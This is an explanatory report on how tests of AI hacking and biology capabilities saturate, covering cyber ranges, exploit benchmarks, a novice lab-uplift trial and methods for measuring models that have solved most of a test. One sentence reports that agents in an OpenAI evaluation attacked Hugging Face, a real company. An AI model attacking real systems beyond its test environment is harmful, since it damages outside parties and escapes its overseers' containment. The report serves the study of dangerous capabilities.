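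AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* converts the results into time horizons, as METR does for software, but uses an 80% success rate instead of 50%. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so as models improve, the same tasks can measure it for longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon, for example, was 16 minutes, while the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours.

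In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Leaving out any one model keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend implied, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

The revision changes how long a test's tasks need to be. Under the headroom formula, a team that wanted its test to work a year later would have aimed in November for tasks 2.8 times as long as the current horizon, and in February for tasks 5.9 times as long.

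The research firm Lyptus separately estimated a slightly longer doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, based on tests with ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about three hours, a quarter of METR's 12 hours for the same model on software tasks, though the token limits and tasks differed.

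Models also quickly reached the ceiling of AISI's suite. Six of its tasks take people eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, which would be 39 months at AISI's first rate and 23 months at its second. But Mythos Preview came out about six months after Sonnet 4.5. This comparison somewhat overstates the pace, because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best hacking model of its time.

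AISI can still calculate horizons for these models only because it limits them to 2.5 million tokens per task; without the limit, they succeed too often for the calculation to work. A fixed limit is reasonable for following a trend because it makes models from different years comparable, but it is a poor way to rule out a dangerous capability, since an attacker can buy more tokens. AISI spent an average of about $15 per task on one group of tasks that Opus 4.6 solved reliably. AISI's *Are AI evaluations keeping pace with agent performance on cyber tasks?* warns that standard limits may already be causing evaluators to underestimate what models can do.

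### Simulated company networks

Puzzles test one skill at a time, while a real attack on a company requires many steps across many computers. To test whether models can carry out such an attack, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks from a starting point inside. Designing a range takes specialists, and the security company SpecterOps writes in *Cyber Ranges for AI* that AISI credits it with designing and building the ranges AISI has used to track progress. SpecterOps can also run many copies of a range at once, which evaluators need because each attempt can change the network.

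The first widely reported range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones, so a model that doesn't finish still gets a score. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Timing one expert on it would cost $4,000 to $7,000 at the $200 to $350 an hour that METR offers experts.

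AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. AISI then tested a version of Mythos Preview saved later in its development, which completed the range in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it three times.

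With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true rate from 7% to 65%, so chance alone could explain the difference between three and six. The average number of steps is more informative, because every attempt contributes to it.

Small samples are a bigger problem when evaluators want to rule out a capability. If a model had failed all ten attempts, AISI could have ruled out only a success rate above about 26%. Ruling out a 10% rate would take 29 failed attempts, and ruling out a 1% rate would take 299. A full-length attempt with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, so these would cost about $2,500 and $25,000. Building a range costs much more, so evaluators who have one that models still fail could afford far more attempts than they usually make.

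AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control systems. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI learned little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. When a model must complete steps in a fixed order, getting stuck early can hide its ability to carry out dangerous later steps. Testing each part separately would avoid this, though evaluators would then learn less about whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which left AISI with no unsolved range.

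GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the strongest open model AISI had tested. It performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on the puzzles and Opus 4.5 on the ranges, which puts it four to seven months behind the best closed models. Evaluators can therefore keep using a test on open models for a while after it stops being useful for the best closed ones, but probably not for long.

### Testing on real software

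By April 2026, Mythos Preview had saturated nearly all of Anthropic's own tests too, so the company turned to flaws in real programs. The most revealing test used flaws in Firefox 147, a version of the web browser, that an authorized programme had already found and disclosed. *Firefox 147*, another page of notes on the system card, gives Mythos Preview a success rate of 84% at exploiting them, compared with 15.2% for Opus 4.6, although both models had perfect scores on Cybench.

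This difference was important in Anthropic's decision to offer the model only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software. A developer that had relied on Cybench would have seen no difference between the two models.

Evaluators who use real software don't have to invent puzzles, because programmers keep introducing flaws by accident and known flaws are recorded. But the Firefox test may not stay useful much longer than the puzzles did. Scores rose from 15% with Opus 4.6 to 84% with Mythos Preview two months later. Once a flaw is public, AI developers may also train models on it, deliberately or not.

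The gap between the two models was smaller on CyberGym, a larger test of 1,507 past flaws in open-source programs. Anthropic first reported 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for Opus 4.6. It later raised the Opus 4.6 figure to 74%, which narrowed the gap from 16 points to 9.

### Outside review of the evidence

Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating, partly because GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence in June. It combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: three to 13 months). It found that GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (one to five months).

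The models had looked alike because some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and others used benchmarks that were nearly saturated. The gap became clear after other researchers released harder benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which measure how well models exploit known flaws in real software.

These benchmarks also have ceilings below 100%. ExploitGym contains 898 flaws, but its builders estimate that only 60% to 70% can be exploited in the way the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as the maximum score, so a raw score of 50% is 77% of the maximum.

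Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance at finding new flaws. It knew of no unsaturated benchmark for that skill, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 organizations had published. The total was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing included up to $100 million of free usage, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much running them. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

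Field use shows what people can achieve with a model, but a benchmark gives every model the same task and budget. Without a benchmark, Epoch AI couldn't tell whether better results came from a better model or a bigger search. Anthropic has since reported results on ExploitBench, ExploitGym, Firefox 147 and its private OSS-Fuzz test, which Epoch AI considers perhaps the closest thing to a benchmark for finding flaws. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was substantially better than Claude Opus 5 in almost every case.

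### What can a range without defenders show?

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no security staff watching for intruders, little protective software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's success that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Failure on such a range can be more useful than success if the aim is to rule out attacks on well-defended companies. A model that can't take over an undefended network, even with plenty of attempts and a good setup, is unlikely to take over the same network when it is defended. Once a model succeeds, evaluators lose that evidence and still don't know whether it could take over a defended network.

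AISI said in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they would no longer distinguish the best models, and that it planned to add active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends tests with active defenders, because its results suggest that competition puzzles are nearing saturation.

Human defenders would make each test expensive, because a range attempt can last more than a day and someone would have to watch all of it. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes an alternative in which both the attackers and the defenders are AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Unopposed, the attackers took over both of the study's military-style exercise networks. An AI defender can work around the clock and in as many copies of a range as evaluators need, but the attacker's score then depends on how good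 the defender is. To compare models over several years, evaluators would have to keep the same defender, which would become less realistic as real defenders adopted better AI.

### Zero Energy

AISI's next ranges were harder but still had nobody defending them. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The builders didn't plant a weak route for the model to find, as they had in earlier ranges, so AISI couldn't be sure in advance that any route existed.

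AISI needed five months to design, build and secure the Zero Energy range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in all of their completed runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

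| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed runs solved | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate is above 78% with 95% confidence. The best models reached the range's ceiling the first time AISI used it, so the range was effectively never useful for measuring success rates at the frontier. The two models still differ in time and cost, but neither measure helps to put an upper limit on what they can do.

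The range also gave no warning, because one OpenAI model never solved it and the next solved it every time. Barnett and Thiergart had worried that a model could pass the warning level and the dangerous level together. A single range with one final goal is especially prone to this problem, because evaluators learn little about models whose ability is far below or far above what it requires. Several ranges of increasing difficulty would be better, but each would take five months to build, so the work would be slow unless separate teams built them in parallel.

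Zorz lists several reasons for caution about these results. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary user would not get the same help. The range had automated protection on its computers but no security team, and AISI had disabled one Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. AISI also made a setup error that gave the models a better starting position than it intended, and neither five months of expert work nor an outside review caught it before testing. The result is still strong evidence that the models can get through serious technical defences on their own, but weaker evidence about networks where people respond to an attack.

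Harder hacking tests also need stronger containment. This became clear in July 2026, when agents in an evaluation by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a real company. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how AISI paused its own riskiest hacking tests after a separate incident.

### Tests that models still fail

Some hacking tests still have room at the top. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, runs FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

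| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Unlike Zero Energy, FrontierCyber detected some ability in GPT-5.6 Sol and a clear improvement in its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Its difficulty labels are less convincing, because GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. Either the samples are small or the labels don't match what models find difficult, so evaluators shouldn't assume that models will reach the elite level last.

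The zero on elite challenges would be evidence of safety only if every dangerous act were at least as hard as those challenges. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, its highest threshold for hacking, and AISI considers the Zero Energy results consistent with that rating for both models. For GPT-6 Astra, failure on the elite challenges therefore cannot rule out the danger OpenAI defined, though it may help show how far the model's abilities extend beyond that threshold.

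## Biology tests: fast question sets and slow laboratory trials

Evaluators can let a model attack a simulated network and see whether it gets in, but they can't safely run an equivalent test for biological weapons. Much of the work on such weapons is also done by hand in a laboratory, where a language model can only give advice. One substitute, which takes days, is to ask the model written questions about laboratory work. Another is to run an uplift trial with low-risk laboratory tasks, and the largest one so far took more than a year. By 2025 models were outscoring experts on the questions, but they didn't significantly help novices in that trial finish the tasks.

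### Three widely used question sets

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for Epoch AI, covered the biology tests of eight AI companies. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Three public question sets appeared most often.

Nathaniel Li and colleagues published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) in 2024. It includes 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. They designed it to help researchers make models forget hazardous knowledge. Ho and Berg think many of the questions resemble a science quiz.

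FutureHouse, a research organization, built LAB-Bench the same year to test whether models could be useful assistants in biology research. In one part, ProtocolQA, the model must spot an error that the builders added to a published protocol. Ho and Berg question what this measures, since someone planning an attack could look up the correct version.

They consider the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) much more informative. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio published it in April 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which are about fixing failed experiments and often depend on practical knowledge that isn't on the internet. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its new model, the test has 279 questions, 172 of which need images. Virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

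### When models passed the experts

OpenAI's o3 came out in the same month as VCT. According to an account by one of the people who ran the 153-person trial (METR, 2026), it outscored 94% of the virologists on questions in their specialties. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models on eight question sets. On the text-only part of VCT, the best score had more than quadrupled, and o3 scored twice as high as the experts. Models had also overtaken the experts on a part of LAB-Bench about planning cloning experiments.

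Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that most published biology question sets had saturated quickly. WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated, and VCT was the exception. VCT still has room for higher scores. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on it, three points more than GPT-6 Astra, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

But developers had used these tests mainly to rule out dangerous capabilities, reasoning that a model that answered such questions worse than experts was unlikely to help a novice much. For that purpose, VCT's ceiling was the experts' score rather than 100%. The best model had already passed that score when the test came out, so VCT's useful life for this purpose was close to zero.

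Harder questions haven't solved the problem. SecureBio now has an updated VCT that is harder to pass with shortcuts, as well as three other sets, on human pathogens, molecular biology and highly specialized biology. GPT-6.2 Astra scored far above the median expert on all of them. *Beam Model Technical Report* found that the five leading models scored within one percentage point of each other on one of the newer sets.

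The main advantage of question sets is speed. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. It delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's public release.

### Why a high score is ambiguous

A low score on a biology question set is more conclusive than a high score, which isn't true of software and hacking tests. Answering questions is only a small part of making a weapon, so a model that can't do it probably can't help much with the rest. A model that answers well may or may not be able to help a novice do the rest.

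Some laboratory skills, such as recognizing by eye that cells are unhealthy, are hard to put into words. Novices may also fail to notice when a model is wrong, or not know what to ask next. The questions in VCT and LAB-Bench avoid both difficulties because experts wrote them in technical language and included the relevant details. Someone making a weapon also needs a laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention.

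A high score is still not reassuring. Ho and Berg note that virologists don't seem to consider manual skill a much bigger obstacle than the other obstacles, and that many people already have access to a laboratory. They conclude that the tests make the danger plausible but don't demonstrate it. Anthropic cited similar uncertainty as its reason for adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

Novices can get at least some of this knowledge out of a model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI did better on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet, and in some cases better than experts. This answers the objection to question sets that novices could not extract what a model knows, but the study involved no laboratory work.

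### The 153-person laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial to address that gap. It took place at Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

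Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks, three of which form the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to work alone, with equipment and materials but no instructions for the tasks. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The success rates come from Hong and colleagues and from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

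| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which five people in the internet group and four in the AI group achieved. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or raising it to about 17%.

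The trial showed signs of a modest benefit from AI. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Using a statistical model that pools all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this model after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report.

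### Why the result is so imprecise

Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. For rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 8.57 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 8.57 corresponds to a 90% chance of detecting a real improvement and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With the trial's assumptions, the formula gives about 72 people per group, close to the planned 75. But if 6.6% finish without AI, detecting a doubling to 13.2% would take about 350 people per group, more than four times as many as took part in each group.

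Experts had also expected much higher success rates. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while people with a record of accurate forecasting forecast 8% and 16%. If virologists can't predict how many novices will finish, evaluators probably need a larger pilot before they set the size of the next trial.

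### Was it the hands or the advice?

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They found a problem with reading the trial as evidence that laboratory skill protects against misuse even when a model knows the theory. The cloning task they examined begins with choosing materials and a method, which can be done on a computer and needs no manual skill.

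Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 29 used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished the task, or 32% of the group instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. The main result would have changed less. Only 18% of the group succeeded at virus production, so no more than 18% could have completed all three core tasks, however good the advice on cloning.

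Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written questions better. The trial's low success rates are therefore weaker evidence about current models than about models from mid-2025.

The trial could have understated how much AI could help, even in 2025. Participants got only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. A determined attacker would have longer than eight weeks to learn. But participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or buy materials, and some tasks were simpler than the real work.

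### How long the trial took

The laboratory sessions were a small part of the project. METR says the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, including designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethics approval and recruiting participants. Nobody has published separate dates for those stages, but the dates of later stages are known.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
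| Design, pilots, approval and recruitment | until 25 June 2025 | at least four months |
| Laboratory sessions | 26 June to 22 August 2025 | eight weeks |
| Analysis and writing | 22 August 2025 to 18 February 2026 | almost 26 weeks |

The first length assumes that METR's "over a year" ran until publication. If that period ended when the laboratory work did, preparation took at least ten months.

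By the time the results came out, the three companies had released at least seven newer models: GPT-5, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Participants got GPT-5 only on 7 August and Opus 4.1 only on 18 August, four days before the sessions ended.

Almost eight months passed between the first session and publication. In that time, the best models' time horizon would have doubled 1.1 times at METR's long-run rate of once every seven months, or 2.2 times at the recent rate of once every 3.6 months. By early December 2026, it would have doubled between 2.5 and 4.8 times since the first session.

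Those rates come from software, and biology may be slower. If o3's score on the whole of VCT was also about twice the experts', it was around 43%, and the best score has since risen to 61%. That would mean the odds of a correct answer doubled once in 19 months, while the odds of success on the Remote Labor Index doubled every 2.7 months. The comparison is rough, partly because errors in VCT's answer key could be holding down the best scores, but it is a reason not to assume that a biology trial goes out of date as fast as a software test.

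Shortening the analysis would do the most to reduce the most visible part of the delay, the 26 weeks between the last session and publication. That is more than three times as long as the sessions themselves. Developers could also use the findings before the paper is ready, as long as an independent group has checked them.

### A moving target

New models released during a trial create a second problem, which 16 people who had worked on uplift trials described to Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. If participants switch to each new model, the result is an average over several models and may not describe any of them. Organizers who keep one version throughout know which model they tested, but that model may be obsolete by the time they publish. Hong and colleagues let participants switch, which is closer to how a real novice would behave.

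The comparison group is also becoming less like people outside the trial as AI becomes part of ordinary searching. To give 76 people an internet without AI, the organizers had to block chatbots and the AI summaries that now appear in search engines, and four people still reported using AI tools occasionally. Future trials might have to compare new models with older ones, as METR did in its pilot with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, but this would not show how much AI helps a novice compared with having no AI at all.

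### Smaller trials

Some earlier trials were quicker but much less conclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists two from 2025 that involved laboratory work. Anthropic's trial had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. The other had ten participants, five with AI and five without, and its results tended to favour the group with AI.

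Trials this small can't rule out much. If four novices with AI all fail, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is still 53%. A developer might detect a very large effect in such a trial, but a modest one would look like chance.

Developers also run trials in which people write plans instead of doing laboratory work. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, and people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic had set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times. Ho and Berg point out that the internet group scored 25%, so five times that would be 125%. If scores can't exceed 100%, no model could have reached the threshold. Anthropic didn't publish the range of possible scores, so outsiders can't tell whether this was a real flaw.

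Trials with experts may matter more than trials with novices, since experts need less help to become dangerous. METR expects expert trials to be substantially harder to run. Expert teams are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the task is new research instead of an established procedure.

### Can slow trials calibrate fast tests?

METR argues that not every model needs its own trial. Developers could keep using question sets before each release and run trials, perhaps twice a year, to check how far to trust the scores. If a trial found more danger than expected, a developer could tighten the safeguards on a model it had already released. METR accepts that this doesn't work if anyone can download the model's weights, since the developer can't take them back, or if the damage before the next trial could be intolerable.

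The shortage of people who can run a trial is a bigger obstacle than cost. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Most of that went on fixed costs, so adding another model is relatively cheap. If each trial takes a little over a year and a new one has to finish every six months, at least three must be under way at any time. Three trials with four people each would need a dozen specialists, though METR expects later trials to be faster.

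The 2025 trial did correct people's expectations. After the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey learned the results, their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also agreed much more closely with each other. For a repeat in 2026 with newer models, their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would finish, and half of the forecasters said between 6% and 7.5%.

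That agreement looks too close. One more success in a group of 77 moves the rate by 1.3 percentage points, so the result of a repeat trial could easily fall outside the range by chance alone. The forecasters also answered before Rodriguez and colleagues found that bad advice had stopped many participants before the practical work began.

A single trial can't calibrate a question set very well, because it measures uplift at roughly one level of ability. Active Site's trial measured it when the best model scored about twice as high as experts on VCT. To predict the uplift from a model that scores nearly three times as high as experts, evaluators would need to know how uplift changes as scores rise, which takes at least two trials with models of different ability. Active Site plans to repeat its trial, and the second result would therefore be more useful than the first.

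Until then, the records of the first trial may be the most useful thing it produced. They contain thousands of questions that novices asked, including vague and confused ones that an expert would never write. Evaluators can check within days whether a new model answers them correctly, as they do with VCT, and the questions reflect what novices need to know. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, takes a similar approach, with 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data instead of tidy figures from papers. Both kinds of test can show whether a model's advice is getting better, but finding out whether novices can carry it out still takes several weeks in a laboratory.

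## Measuring models after they solve most of a test

Laboratory trials, timed baselines and simulated networks take months to prepare. Evaluators can avoid some of that work by getting more information out of tests that models have nearly solved, or by studying what people already do with AI. Most of these methods show how fast models are improving, but few provide enough evidence to rule out a dangerous capability.

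### Putting many tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. It draws on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In the basic version, a model's expected score depends on the distance between its ability, θ, and the test's difficulty, b:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

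The factor a sets how quickly scores rise with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

Suppose a is 1, test A has a difficulty of 0, and nobody knows the difficulty of a newer test, B. An old model scores 73% on A, which gives it an ability of 1. Another model takes both tests, scoring 88% on A and 27% on B. Its score on A gives it an ability of 2, and its score on B means that B's difficulty is one unit higher than that, at 3. A new model that takes only B and scores 50% therefore has an ability of 3. It is two units ahead of the old model, although the two models took no test in common.

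Saturated tests are still useful here because they connect old models to new ones, so no single suite has to cover every level of ability. But the index still needs hard questions at the top. If B has 100 questions, these are the abilities it can measure:

| Correct answers on B | Estimated ability | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 3.0 | 2.6 to 3.4 |
| 90 | 5.2 | 4.5 to 6.0 |
| 98 | 6.9 | 5.6 to 9.0 |
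| 100 | no upper limit | above 6.3 |

Adding results from A wouldn't help, because a model with an ability of 7 would fail only about one in 1,100 of A's questions. Measuring stronger models requires writing harder questions.

The index is good for following a trend, and METR used it in its assessment of Anthropic, but it is a poor guide to what work a model can do. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the organization's standard for employees, including the two models at the top of the index. To use the index to rule out danger, a developer would also have to know the value at which a model becomes dangerous, which requires testing the dangerous ability itself.

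### Comparing how models solve the same task

Two models can both get full marks on a task even if one goes straight to the answer and the other makes a dozen wrong turns. The transcript, which records a model's reasoning, messages and tool use, shows the difference. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations, tested whether transcripts of solved tasks can predict how models will do on harder ones.

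The researchers simulated saturation with old results in science, mathematics, coding and hacking. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and treated a task as saturated if the three strongest models from the previous half-year had all solved it. They used the remaining, harder tasks to measure each new model's true ability on a scale like the one above.

A language model then read pairs of correct solutions to the same saturated task and had to choose which came from the more capable model. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders in case it favoured whichever solution came first. They used comparisons among older models of known ability to measure how the judge's preferences related to differences in ability, then used that relationship to estimate the abilities of the new models.

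For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the predictions had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that each new model was as good as the average older one. Scoring transcripts one at a time, or using features such as their length, did much worse than comparing them. Comparing the transcripts for one half-year in one field cost $55 to $105.

An error of 0.26 is still large for a safety decision. It means predictions are typically off by about 0.5 units, the square root of the error. In hacking, where the error was also 0.26, the best model in the study improved by 0.8 units from one half-year to the next, so a typical miss equals nearly four months of progress. To be 95% sure of not underestimating a model, an evaluator would have to add about one unit to the prediction, or more than half a year of progress.

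The advantage also shrinks under stricter definitions of saturation. The table gives the judge's error as a fraction of the error from assuming an average model, so a value of 1 means reading the transcripts didn't help.

| Models that had to solve a task | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Hacking | All fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three strongest older models | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
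| Six strongest older models | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Every model, old and new | 1.18 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

Part of the decline comes from losing tasks that weaker models fail, because those tasks make it easiest to tell a strong solution from a weak one. Those tasks also move into the harder set, which changes the ability the judge has to predict. Coding and hacking hold up best, probably because models take many steps on these tasks and can differ at each one. This is encouraging for hacking tests, where evaluators have run short of unsolved tasks.

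The method did worst when developers introduced a new kind of model in early 2025. These reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. The judge underestimated five of them by 2.1 to 3.0 units on mathematics. Its error was 6.20 for these models, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning from the judge reduced the error only to 3.37. A developer who relied on these predictions to rule out dangerous capabilities would have been reassured just when models had improved sharply.

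The Center for AI Safety's automated judge for freelance work made the opposite error, scoring newer models too highly. Both judges worked on familiar models but failed on unfamiliar ones, and evaluators could discover this only by checking the judges' results against something else.

Judges also need up-to-date reference models. On science questions, the error for models from early 2026 was 0.25 with references from late 2025, but 10.39 with references from 2023. Evaluators need tasks that the reference models haven't all solved to measure how able those models are. Pairwise judging can therefore keep a saturated test useful for about another six months while evaluators build a harder one, but it can't replace the harder test.

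The comparison is also less accurate when developers hide their models' reasoning. Without the reasoning, the error rose from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.20 to 0.75 in hacking. Pairwise judging still beat the simple assumption for all six closed models tested on coding tasks, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An outside evaluator could use pairwise judging to see whether a new model is more capable than the last one, but not to set a trustworthy upper limit on its ability.

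### Unsolved problems

Evaluators can use an open problem in mathematics as a test without inventing it, solving it in advance or timing a person on it. They still have to be able to check a solution, and in Greg Burnham's experience at Epoch AI, finding suitable problems is slow.

Checking an AI's proof can be fast. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A day later the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Grading new research by hand could have taken specialists months.

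The same proofs show how hard it is to judge an open problem's difficulty beforehand. Many results in computer science rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. In October OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations found by AI. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. An evaluator who had asked for a refutation would probably have rated the task as much harder than it was, and one who had asked for a proof of the hypothesis would have recorded only failures, however able the models became.

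A solved problem is hard to reuse because developers can train the next model on the published proof. It also cannot rank the models that solve it. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, on the same day. The problem had been open since the late 1970s, but the two proofs did not show which company was ahead.

A model's failure to solve open problems doesn't rule out dangerous capabilities, because these problems are far harder than most dangerous acts. A model that can't settle P versus NP, for example, may still be able to break into a company's network. But open problems can reveal a large advance that ordinary tests, with their lower ceilings, would miss.

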